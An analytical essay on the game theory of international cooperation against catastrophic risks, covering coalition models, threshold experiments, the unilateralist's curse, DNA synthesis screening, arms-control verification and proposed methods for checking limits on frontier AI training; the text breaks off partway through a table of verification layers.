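Clearing landmines is a total-effort good. Each mine removed makes a field safer, even if some countries do nothing. Guarding highly enriched uranium is a weakest-link good, because a thief will go to the worst-guarded store, however well the others are protected. A vaccine against a weaponized germ is a best-shot good. Only one laboratory needs to develop a vaccine that works, provided that someone makes and distributes enough doses.

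Free riding should be rarest for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in laboratory experiments. A country can skip vaccine research and hope that somebody else will do it, but it can't count on a neighbour to make up for badly guarded uranium. But the result depends on everyone wanting the good. A government that is poor, distracted or hostile may not care much about guarding its uranium, and other countries can't make up for its neglect.

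A best-shot good requires one capable country, while a weakest-link good requires every country that has the dangerous material. A total-effort good requires no fixed number of countries, and how many join depends on what each would gain by staying out.

### Why large coalitions unravel

In the early 1990s, Scott Barrett and other economists worked out how many countries would join a treaty if nobody could force them to. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) derives the result for greenhouse gases, but the same algebra applies to any good that depends on countries' total effort, such as a shared system for detecting disease outbreaks.

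In a simple model with *n* identical countries, each unit of effort by any country is worth 1 to every country. A country that makes *x* units of effort gives up *x*²/2, so it gives up more for each extra unit than for the one before. A country acting alone maximizes *x* − *x*²/2 by making 1 unit of effort. In a coalition of *k* countries, each member also counts the benefit to the other members, so it maximizes *kx* − *x*²/2 by making *k* units.

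The coalition's total effort is *k*² and the outsiders' is *n* − *k*, so a member gets

*k*² + (*n* − *k*) − *k*²/2.

If it leaves, the *k* − 1 remaining members cut their effort to *k* − 1 each, and the leaver goes back to 1 unit. It then gets

(*k* − 1)² + (*n* − *k* + 1) − 1/2.

The gain from staying is the difference, −(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2. A member is at least as well off staying only if

(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0,

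so no coalition of more than three is stable.

With ten countries, full cooperation would be worth 50 to each, compared with 9.5 if nobody cooperated. But a country that left the full coalition would get 81.5. In the coalition of three that survives, each member gets 11.5 and each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5. The ten countries' combined gain over no cooperation is then about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

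In this model, at least, convincing governments that a danger is worse than they thought does not bring more of them into a treaty. If every unit of effort were worth twice as much, members would work harder, but the rewards for leaving and staying would grow in the same proportion, so the limit would still be three members.

Real treaties often have far more than the three members the model allows, a contrast that economists call the "Paradox of International Agreements," according to Harstad. This is partly because the limit of three depends on the particular costs and benefits in the model. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a linear prisoner's dilemma with many players and found that the maximum number of countries able to sustain full cooperation ranged from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem.

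Countries can also agree to do less. Suppose the members of the ten-country treaty agree to only two-ninths of the extra effort that would be best for them, so each contributes 3 units instead of 10. Suppose also that a smaller coalition would scale back by the same rule. No country then gains by leaving, and each gets 25.5. Downs and his co-authors would call this treaty shallow, but it leaves every country better off than the deep treaty with three members would, including the countries outside that treaty.

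The model leaves out rivalry. If a country stays out of an agreement on disease monitoring, the members lose only what it would have contributed. With an arms agreement, the country may also use the time to build the weapon, and the members may then leave in order to catch up.

### Penalties and minimum membership

Suppose that each member of the coalition restricts trade with outsiders, at a cost to an outsider of *t* per member. A country that leaves a coalition of *k* then loses *t*(*k* − 1), which cancels the temptation if

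*t* ≥ (*k* − 3)/2.

For ten countries, *t* = 3.5 is enough to keep all of them in. The Montreal Protocol kept its members this way, partly because each country could expect the others to join. The calculation leaves out what the restrictions cost members. They would lose little by shutting out a small country but much more by shutting out the United States or China, and no limit on frontier AI would achieve much without them.

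A treaty can also include a minimum-participation clause, under which it takes effect only after a set number of countries have joined. If the ten-country treaty lapses as soon as anyone leaves, a country that leaves gets 9.5 instead of 81.5, so every country stays. But a country thinking of leaving may not believe the treaty would lapse, because the other nine could get 41.5 each by carrying on without it.

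A treaty that can't take effect until certain countries ratify it gives each of those countries a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it has never taken effect because some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

Harstad points out another weakness of the basic model, in which a country can leave without making any other country reconsider. If countries expect one departure to set off others, they have more reason to stay. The landmine treaty shows that departures can spread, since five of Russia's neighbours and near neighbours decided to leave within months of each other. But the expectation that others would leave didn't keep these countries in the treaty, because they wanted to have mines again.

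### Known and unknown thresholds

Sometimes the threat of catastrophe is enough to keep countries in an agreement, without penalties from any government. If everyone knows exactly how much effort will prevent the catastrophe, and each country's share is worth contributing, a country that drops out brings the catastrophe on itself too. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that in this case "nature herself enforces an agreement."

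Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. They did not tell the students that the game was about the climate. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each group member, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

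If each player buys 15 chips, the group just reaches 150, and each player spends €6. A player who buys none saves €6 but loses €0.75 in payments from the missing chips and also loses the €15. Nobody gains by dropping out alone, so the game is a stag hunt with ten players.

For half the groups, a computerized spinning wheel chose a threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips. The group would still have done best by buying 200. But within that range, each extra €1 chip cut the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. The nine other players got the remaining €1.80 of benefit, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma again.

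Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe, and in the two that failed, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. All 20 groups that didn't know the threshold failed. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance. These groups had set higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, averaging more than 166 chips, but bought fewer than 80 on average. Making the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, had no significant effect.

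The theory also predicts how much uncertainty is too much. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, and the others have bought their share of the safe amount, one more chip reduces a player's expected loss by €15/*w*. Its net cost is €0.95, so buying it pays only if *w* is less than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg compared five ranges, with ten groups for each, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

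| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Widening the range by only five chips at each end eliminated cooperation.

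The students in these experiments played once for a few euros, whereas governments can punish each other or renegotiate. The results are still discouraging for AI, because researchers disagree about which abilities would make a model catastrophic and how many years away today's models are from having them, so the range of possible thresholds is very wide. Governments could choose a limit themselves, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training. But crossing that limit wouldn't in itself cause a catastrophe, so countries would need some other reason to respect it.

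*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing none. But in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) found that this uncertainty is especially harmful for weakest-link goods, because the other players can't compensate for one low contribution.

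### The unilateralist's curse

Some dangers can come from one well-meaning person misjudging a risk, even when no one is free-riding. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each do something that would affect everyone, and who all care only about the common good. If each acts on personal judgment, someone will act more often than is best for the group, because the person most likely to act is the one who has most underestimated the harm.

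Suppose that *n* independent actors could each release something dangerous, such as a recipe for a pathogen, and that each has a chance *p* of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5 percent, that chance is 40 percent with ten actors and 92 percent with fifty. With fifty actors, it would fall to 5 percent only if *p* were about 0.1 percent, roughly one-fiftieth as high.

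The formula assumes that the actors make independent mistakes. If ten laboratories all follow the same expert review, only one judgment can be wrong, and the risk stays near 5 percent. This is why the usual solutions have the actors talk to each other first. Schubert's (2022) encyclopedia entry on the curse lists group decisions, deliberation before acting, and a norm of deferring to the others as remedies. Its examples of the problem include leaks about weapons technology and the decision to introduce rabbits to Australia.

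Deferring to others can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the idea that people should usually hold back, and many useful inventions and disclosures would not exist if everyone had waited for their colleagues to approve. Requiring unanimity also makes treaties hard to adopt. If each of fifty governments independently has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a text, and any one objection can block it, the text will fail 92 percent of the time. So although requiring unanimity before anyone releases a dangerous recipe is cautious, requiring it at a disarmament conference mostly leaves the weapons in place.

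For most inventions, the benefits of letting people act alone probably outweigh the harm, because others can correct a mistake afterwards. That reasoning fails when nobody can undo a release and the harm could be catastrophic.

### Frontier chips and open-weight models

Very few countries would have to cooperate to limit the training of frontier AI models. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits in commercial production. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely to designs by Nvidia and other American companies. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, supply nearly all the fast memory these chips need.

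The governments of those places, together with Japan, which provides essential materials and equipment, could restrict the supply of chips if they could track where the chips went. China would have to accept limits too, because it makes its own AI chips, though less advanced ones. That is only about half a dozen parties, and each would lose a great deal if the others shut it out of their markets. Frontier training may be the catastrophic technology on which a small coalition could achieve the most.

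The advantage may not last. Computing needs are falling, as Barnett describes, so a limit on chips will stop fewer people each year. China also has a strong reason to build a complete chip industry, and export restrictions strengthen that reason.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, spread the same abilities much further. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, so when a closed model gains a dangerous ability, governments have roughly that long before anyone with suitable hardware may have it too. Once an open-weight model is published, its developer can't recall the copies, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An agreement therefore has to include every developer capable of training such a model before any of them publishes one, because no treaty can include everyone who would then have a copy.

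Publishing models is therefore a clear example of the unilateralist's curse. If nine developers keep their models closed, a tenth can still make the ability available to everyone. The tenth may have decent reasons, such as helping defenders or preventing a few companies from controlling the technology, and for most models those reasons are enough to justify publication. But developers have to judge when a model has become too dangerous to publish, and competitors who publish first gain users.

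Cyberattacks show what happens when capable models are widely available. In autumn 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. An attacker can run an open model privately. Keeping a model's parameters secret does not by itself keep it away from criminals, because they might buy access to it from a reseller.

Societies absorb the losses from ordinary cyberattacks, but a single successful attack with an engineered pathogen could do more harm than they can absorb. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), advances in generative AI now affect nearly every step of developing a biological weapon. The number of people who might be able to build one is therefore probably growing, though this doesn't mean that a model can take a novice all the way to a working weapon. Governments can't count these people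 or negotiate with them, but they can try to control something that all of them would need.

### Screening DNA orders

Mehta and Hopkins regard DNA synthesis as the most important place to stop misuse, because it is where a sequence on a computer becomes physical genetic material. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, verify the customer's identity, and investigate worrying matches before deciding whether to fill the order. Even companies that screen get uneven results. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which nearly all of 38 suppliers filled orders they should have stopped.

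Screening follows the weakest-link rule, so it can fail if a single supplier country stays out. A buyer whom every American and European company turns away needs only one supplier elsewhere that doesn't screen. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without advertising it, and the count ignores company size. Still, much of the world has no rules on screening, often because governments have never considered it. Companies that skip screening can also charge less and deliver faster, while benefiting from whatever safety other companies' screening provides.

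Screening by only some suppliers is useful as long as malicious buyers don't know which ones don't screen. The biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through. If 80 percent screened, and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 percent of the time, while one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never fail. Secrecy can therefore turn a weakest-link problem into something closer to a total-effort one, in which each additional supplier that screens makes everyone safer.

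The law still falls short of even that partial coverage. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone receiving federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers and report suspicious orders. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

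The policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. That is a large gap, since an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could be the basis for covering the rest, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that binds every supplier, whoever the customer is.

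Other governments have mostly made proposals. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act would make screening compulsory for every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect it to be adopted before 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and by August 2026 its government was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026). China and India have no national policy, though some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined an industry consortium whose members promise to screen.

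Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could spread without a treaty. American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep selling to them. They estimate that rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This is the trade penalty from the coalition model, and it should bring in most large companies. But it gives suppliers with no American customers no reason to change, and a determined attacker needs only one of them.

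Some laboratories also don't have to order DNA because they can make it on their own benchtop machines. The American policy requires new machines to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't cleared. It doesn't cover the many machines already in use, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in a Chinese newspaper's report on the policy, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Manufacturers may offer to buy back the old machines, but they don't have to.

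## Why checking compliance is hard between rivals

Even when every necessary country has joined an agreement, each one needs to know whether the others are keeping it. They could find out through inspections, but rivals often refuse to be inspected even when they have no banned weapons to hide.

In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2 percent of its output. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) find it puzzling that states pay for arms races. A state arms to get more of what it wants in its disputes. If both sides can foresee how an arms race would turn out, they could agree on that result at the start and save the money.

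The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete according to Coe and Vaynman, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect it. If inspectors could visit any place at any time, they would notice a violation at once, and neither side would have to trust the other.

In their view, rivals keep inspectors out because of the transparency–security trade-off. Inspections open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no forbidden missiles may also learn what other weapons it holds and how to attack it.

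### How much detection a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period. One might arm, and the other monitors it. In each period, the first state can spend *k* for a chance *λ* of acquiring a new weapon. If it succeeds, it reveals the weapon to use it as leverage. If it fails, the monitor has a chance *τ* of detecting the attempt. Under a deal, the first state agrees not to try, and the monitor gives it a larger share in return. If the monitor catches it cheating, the deal ends and the two go back to an arms race or a war.

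The first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*).

The right side is the temptation to cheat. *W* is what the state can expect once it has the weapon, and *V* is what it gets if the monitor punishes it. The state spends *k* on the attempt and gains *W* − *V* with probability *λ*. On the left, *S* is the surplus, the total the two states save by having a deal, and so the most the monitor can offer as a reward. The cheater loses this reward if the weapon appears (probability *λ*) or if the attempt fails and the monitor notices it (probability *τ*(1 − *λ*)). As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *δ* is the weight on the next period.

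Suppose *δ* is 0.9, which makes all the periods together worth 10. A conflict would leave the monitor with 5 and the other state with *V* = 3, so avoiding it saves *S* = 2. Let *W* be 7 and *k* be 0.05. If *λ* is 0.3, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.03, and the left side is 0.54 + 1.26*τ*. The monitor's chance of detecting a failed attempt, *τ*, must then be at least 39 percent. This minimum rises to 62 percent if *λ* is 0.4 and 94 percent if *λ* is 0.5.

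In this example, even certain detection isn't enough above about 0.51, because the monitor learns of each attempt only in the following period. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming that periods are short, so little can happen before the monitor reacts. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, but less so for a weapon that a state could finish within days of deciding to cheat.

A more destructive conflict makes a deal easier. If conflict left the arming state with 2 instead of 3, the surplus would rise to 3, and at *λ* = 0.3 the monitor would need only a 26 percent chance of detection.

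When a country's spies and satellites can already detect this much, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspections. Otherwise they need an open deal, with inspections. In their model, an open deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, however tempting the weapon. A country might respond slowly to its rival's cheating, but it would have responded just as slowly if the rival had armed without a deal, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime.

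### How openness can make a deal impossible

In practice, inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying, and the extra information makes that state easier to attack. The inspecting state will keep a deal only if it gets at least as much from it as it could by attacking. As its inspectors learn more, it demands more, which leaves less for the inspected state. At some point the inspected state does better by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

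Let *A* be the monitor's payoff from attacking while the other state is open. The security requirement is

1 + *δA* − *k* + *δ*[*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*),

where *V* is now what the arming state gets from conflict after closing its doors. With the earlier numbers and *λ* = 0.3, *A* can be at most 5.86, compared with the 5 that the monitor would get by attacking a closed state.

Suppose the monitor's own intelligence services would detect 20 percent of failed attempts, and inspections can raise that figure. Each extra 10 percentage points of detection also increases what the monitor would gain from an attack, at the other state's expense, and the outcome depends on the size of that increase.

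| Added value of attacking, per 10 points of detection | Detection the monitor needs | Detection the inspected state can accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | Any level | Yes |
| 0.1 | 44% | Any level | Yes |
| 0.2 | 53% | Up to 63% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 73% | Up to 49% | No |

In the lower rows, the monitor demands more for itself, which leaves the other state a smaller reward for complying, so the monitor needs more detection. In the last row, no level of openness satisfies both sides, although both would be better off with a deal than with a conflict. If *λ* rises to 0.4, even an added value of 0.1 rules out a deal, because the monitor needs 83 percent detection and the other state can accept at most 66 percent.

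These payoffs are invented, and no government could measure its own so exactly. The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to see and what else is nearby. Inspectors would visit a few large plants to check a ban on making uranium or plutonium for bombs. Checking a ban on turning freely available material into bombs might mean searching many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. A secretive government also has more to lose from inspections than one whose newspapers already report on its army. Coe and Vaynman show that when both sides can arm, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

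### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under United Nations inspection. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States had little chance of confirming the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. The truth came out only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

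Giving inspectors full access would have endangered Saddam. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Captured tapes record Saddam's officials discussing whether the latest inspection request would threaten the regime. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

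Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and gave them prompt access to nearly every site they asked to see, including palaces, yet the United States invaded less than four months later. The evidence is much stronger on why Saddam obstructed inspectors than on what would have satisfied Washington.

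### Warships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

In treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could follow its progress. The British Admiralty thought inspecting the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary."

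The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have kept track of such changes. The Allies knew inspections could work because they had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War.

Britain would not accept such supervision itself. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn about the defences of the Philippines.

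This is the most convincing of the tests, because it compares different weapons while keeping the period and most of the governments the same. Coe and Vaynman also found little support in the records for the idea that governments had simply wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, and the negotiators couldn't agree on which weapons were offensive. The naval treaties were still open to cheating. Spies couldn't detect small excesses in tonnage, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that Germany and Japan both broke their naval commitments.

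### Missiles during the Cold War

In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their numbers of missiles and bombers. The United States asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either, partly because inspectors might learn how American warheads worked. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which limited launchers for long-range missiles and relied on satellites to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. The treaty's details support this explanation, because the treaty counted silos and submarines, which satellites could reliably see, rather than the missiles themselves.

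But other things had changed besides satellites. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, which made the two hard to tell apart. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, so analysts could distinguish them. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union permanently behind in numbers. Because the one failure and the one success differed in all these ways, comparing them can't establish which difference mattered most.

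The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The missiles' mobile launchers could move at night and hide from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, but its officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might see in return, including stealth technology and radar. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

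One Soviet factory was especially hard to monitor because it made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. American experts designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured a missile's second stage, where the two types differed, without opening the missile's canister. Inspectors could then identify a banned missile without learning the technical details of the permitted one.

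Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly trying to avoid embarrassment. In a 1986 debate about inspecting conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame" in the Soviet divisions in Europe, but the Politburo overruled him.

Coe and Vaynman describe the INF talks as failing in 1980–83, when the trade-off seemed severe, and succeeding in 1985–87, when it seemed mild. But the press reports they cite on Washington's doubts date from 1987. American officials seem to have thought hard about the risks only when a treaty was close and Soviet inspectors might actually come. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that some earlier American demands for inspections were insincere, because Washington expected Moscow to refuse.

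Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some of the most important rivalries in history, but it didn't cause all of that spending. It blocked only some of the proposed treaties, and governments would have spent much of the money even if every treaty had succeeded. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings for their variety, so the figure isn't evidence of how often the trade-off is the main obstacle in other rivalries.

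### How dual use changes the prospects

States have managed to limit many weapons, even though almost all weapons are related to some civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difficulty of limiting a technology depends on how easily an observer can distinguish its military use from its civilian use, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they see more military and civilian activity unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widely used.

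| Military use easy to distinguish? | Range of uses | Examples | Prospects for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Best |
| No | Narrow | Nuclear and chemical technology | Modest; states need close inspections but can tolerate them |
| Yes | Wide | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Modest; states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| No | Wide | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Worst |

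Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about the country's tanks and aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military concerns. They also thought inspections could help by reassuring Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

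Vaynman and Volpe call the last row of the table the "dead zone." Spacecraft entered it during the 1970s. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by then satellites were serving many parts of the armed forces and the economy. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans insisted it wasn't a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

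Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, so they cannot easily be accused of picking convenient examples. But they classified the technologies themselves, and deciding what counts as a "wide" range of uses takes judgment. Treaties are also still possible in the dead zone. The Biological Weapons Convention falls within it, though it has no inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. Its purpose may be visible only in its code, and a government that revealed the code might expose other weapons and commercial products that use it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise says that limits on military AI are probably harder to verify than limits on biological weapons, partly because software is intangible and changes quickly. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead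 of which ones they have. Under such limits, as they admit, other states can respond only after the damage is done, which would be too late for a catastrophic technology.

Other writers are more hopeful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that safeguards built into AI chips could help resolve the trade-off. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) contends that states could control the development of superintelligence even if the trade-off remained far from ideal. Coe and Vaynman's model lends the second claim some support, since a deal needs less detection when the alternative to it is worse.

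### When better monitoring helps

Better monitoring technology doesn't always make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) finds that it helps if countries can use it from outside, as with satellites, because an agreement then reveals nothing that they couldn't already see. A tool that works only with the other side's permission helps if its owner can prove that it collects only the agreed information. The factory-gate scanner came close to meeting this condition, though Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. A more powerful sensor whose owner can't prove its limits may make a rival less willing to sign. Better ways of hiding weapons also make agreement harder, because inspectors then have to search more thoroughly.

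Sometimes no tool can verify compliance without revealing secrets. If an agreement requires a country to disclose where its bases are, an enemy can use the same list to target them.

An international agency could do the checking and report only whether a country had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep everything else secret, which is difficult after what happened to the UN teams in Iraq. To limit the risk of exposing secrets, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of civilian plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

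Governments can also come to fear inspections less. Egel and Vaynman point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that the trade-off depends on what each government believes it must keep secret, and that Soviet leaders changed their minds about this in the mid-1980s.

### Other explanations for failure

Some experts put more weight on politics than on inspections. In *No Losers*, Perkovich attributes the breakdown of nuclear arms control to domestic politics that punish compromise, new technologies, and rivalries among more than two powers. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes trouble mainly because of the trade-off between transparency and security. If governments could safely accept stricter inspections, they could satisfy domestic hawks who expect the other side to cheat. Their argument fits the 1980s better than recent years. The United States and Russia accepted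 on-site inspections under New START for most of a decade, and the treaty still expired without a replacement.

*Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that domestic upheaval can even help rivals reach them. A government that is sure its enemy will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If the enemy gets a new leader or faces unrest, the government becomes less sure, and a deal with strict monitoring may be worth the risk. Friendly states react to the same kind of uncertainty by replacing informal understandings with written agreements, which usually have only light monitoring.

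Another objection is that states negotiate to gain an advantage, and refuse when they can't get one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports that in 1971 the US Defense Department wanted four missile-defence bases for every Soviet one. It also insisted on continued testing, even though a complete ban would have been easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through an unequal deal.

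That answer assumes that both sides agree on who would win an arms race, as they do in the model because each knows the other's payoffs. But suppose that, in the numerical example, the monitor expected 6 from a conflict and the arming state expected 4.5. Their expectations would total 10.5, more than the 10 available, so no deal could satisfy both, however good the inspections were. Two governments that each expected to win a race for advanced AI would have the same problem.

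Some governments may not want stability. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before verification matters, and that today they probably aren't. Coe and Vaynman reply that with good enough monitoring a state's ambitions don't matter, because its rivals can reward it for holding back and respond at once if it doesn't. Egel and Vaynman add that hostile states have reached agreements before. For example, the United States signed the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was violating the ABM Treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk.

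These replies work for a state that wants weapons to get something its rivals could offer it instead. They are much weaker for a government that expects a weapon to give it permanent dominance, because its rivals would have to offer something worth nearly as much.

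## How limits on AI could be checked

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be among the hardest technologies to limit because an inspector might have to read a system's code to learn its purpose. Training a frontier model is easier to observe because it takes tens of thousands of chips, as much electricity as a town, and usually hundreds of people working for months.

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, check their serial numbers and measure the site's power use. Satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment without anyone's permission. Devices on the cables could record the traffic between chips, which is usually much heavier when a developer is training a model than when people are using it. Inspectors could also examine the training records that developers keep, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training, and interview staff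 about what they have been working on.

All this evidence has gaps. A power meter shows that chips are busy but not what they are computing, and training records may be false. The research group Epoch AI admits, in a passage quoted by the news site 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer used its chips as it declared, that the declared models and data obey the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large data centre is missing from the declarations. They need to do all four well, because a cheater will exploit whichever one they do worst.

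### Six layers of verification

Baker and his co-authors, most of them at RAND, describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle do all four tasks, though only for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

| Layer | What it measures | What the inspected state must allow | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and models each chip handles | Chips that both sides trust, which may mean replacing existing ones | Limited versions exist but are probably hackable |
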